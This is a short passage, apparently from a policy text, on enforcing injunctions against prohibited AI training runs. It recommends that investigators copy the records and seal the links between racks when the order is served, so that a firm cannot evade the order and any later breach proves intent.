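An injunction also warns the firm. A firm secretly planning a prohibited run could then delete its configuration files or move the run to rented chips abroad. Investigators should copy the records and disconnect and seal the links between racks on the day they serve the order. If the directors later broke the seals and reconnected the racks for a prohibited run, prosecutors would have strong evidence that they had decided to carry it out, which had previously been hard to prove.
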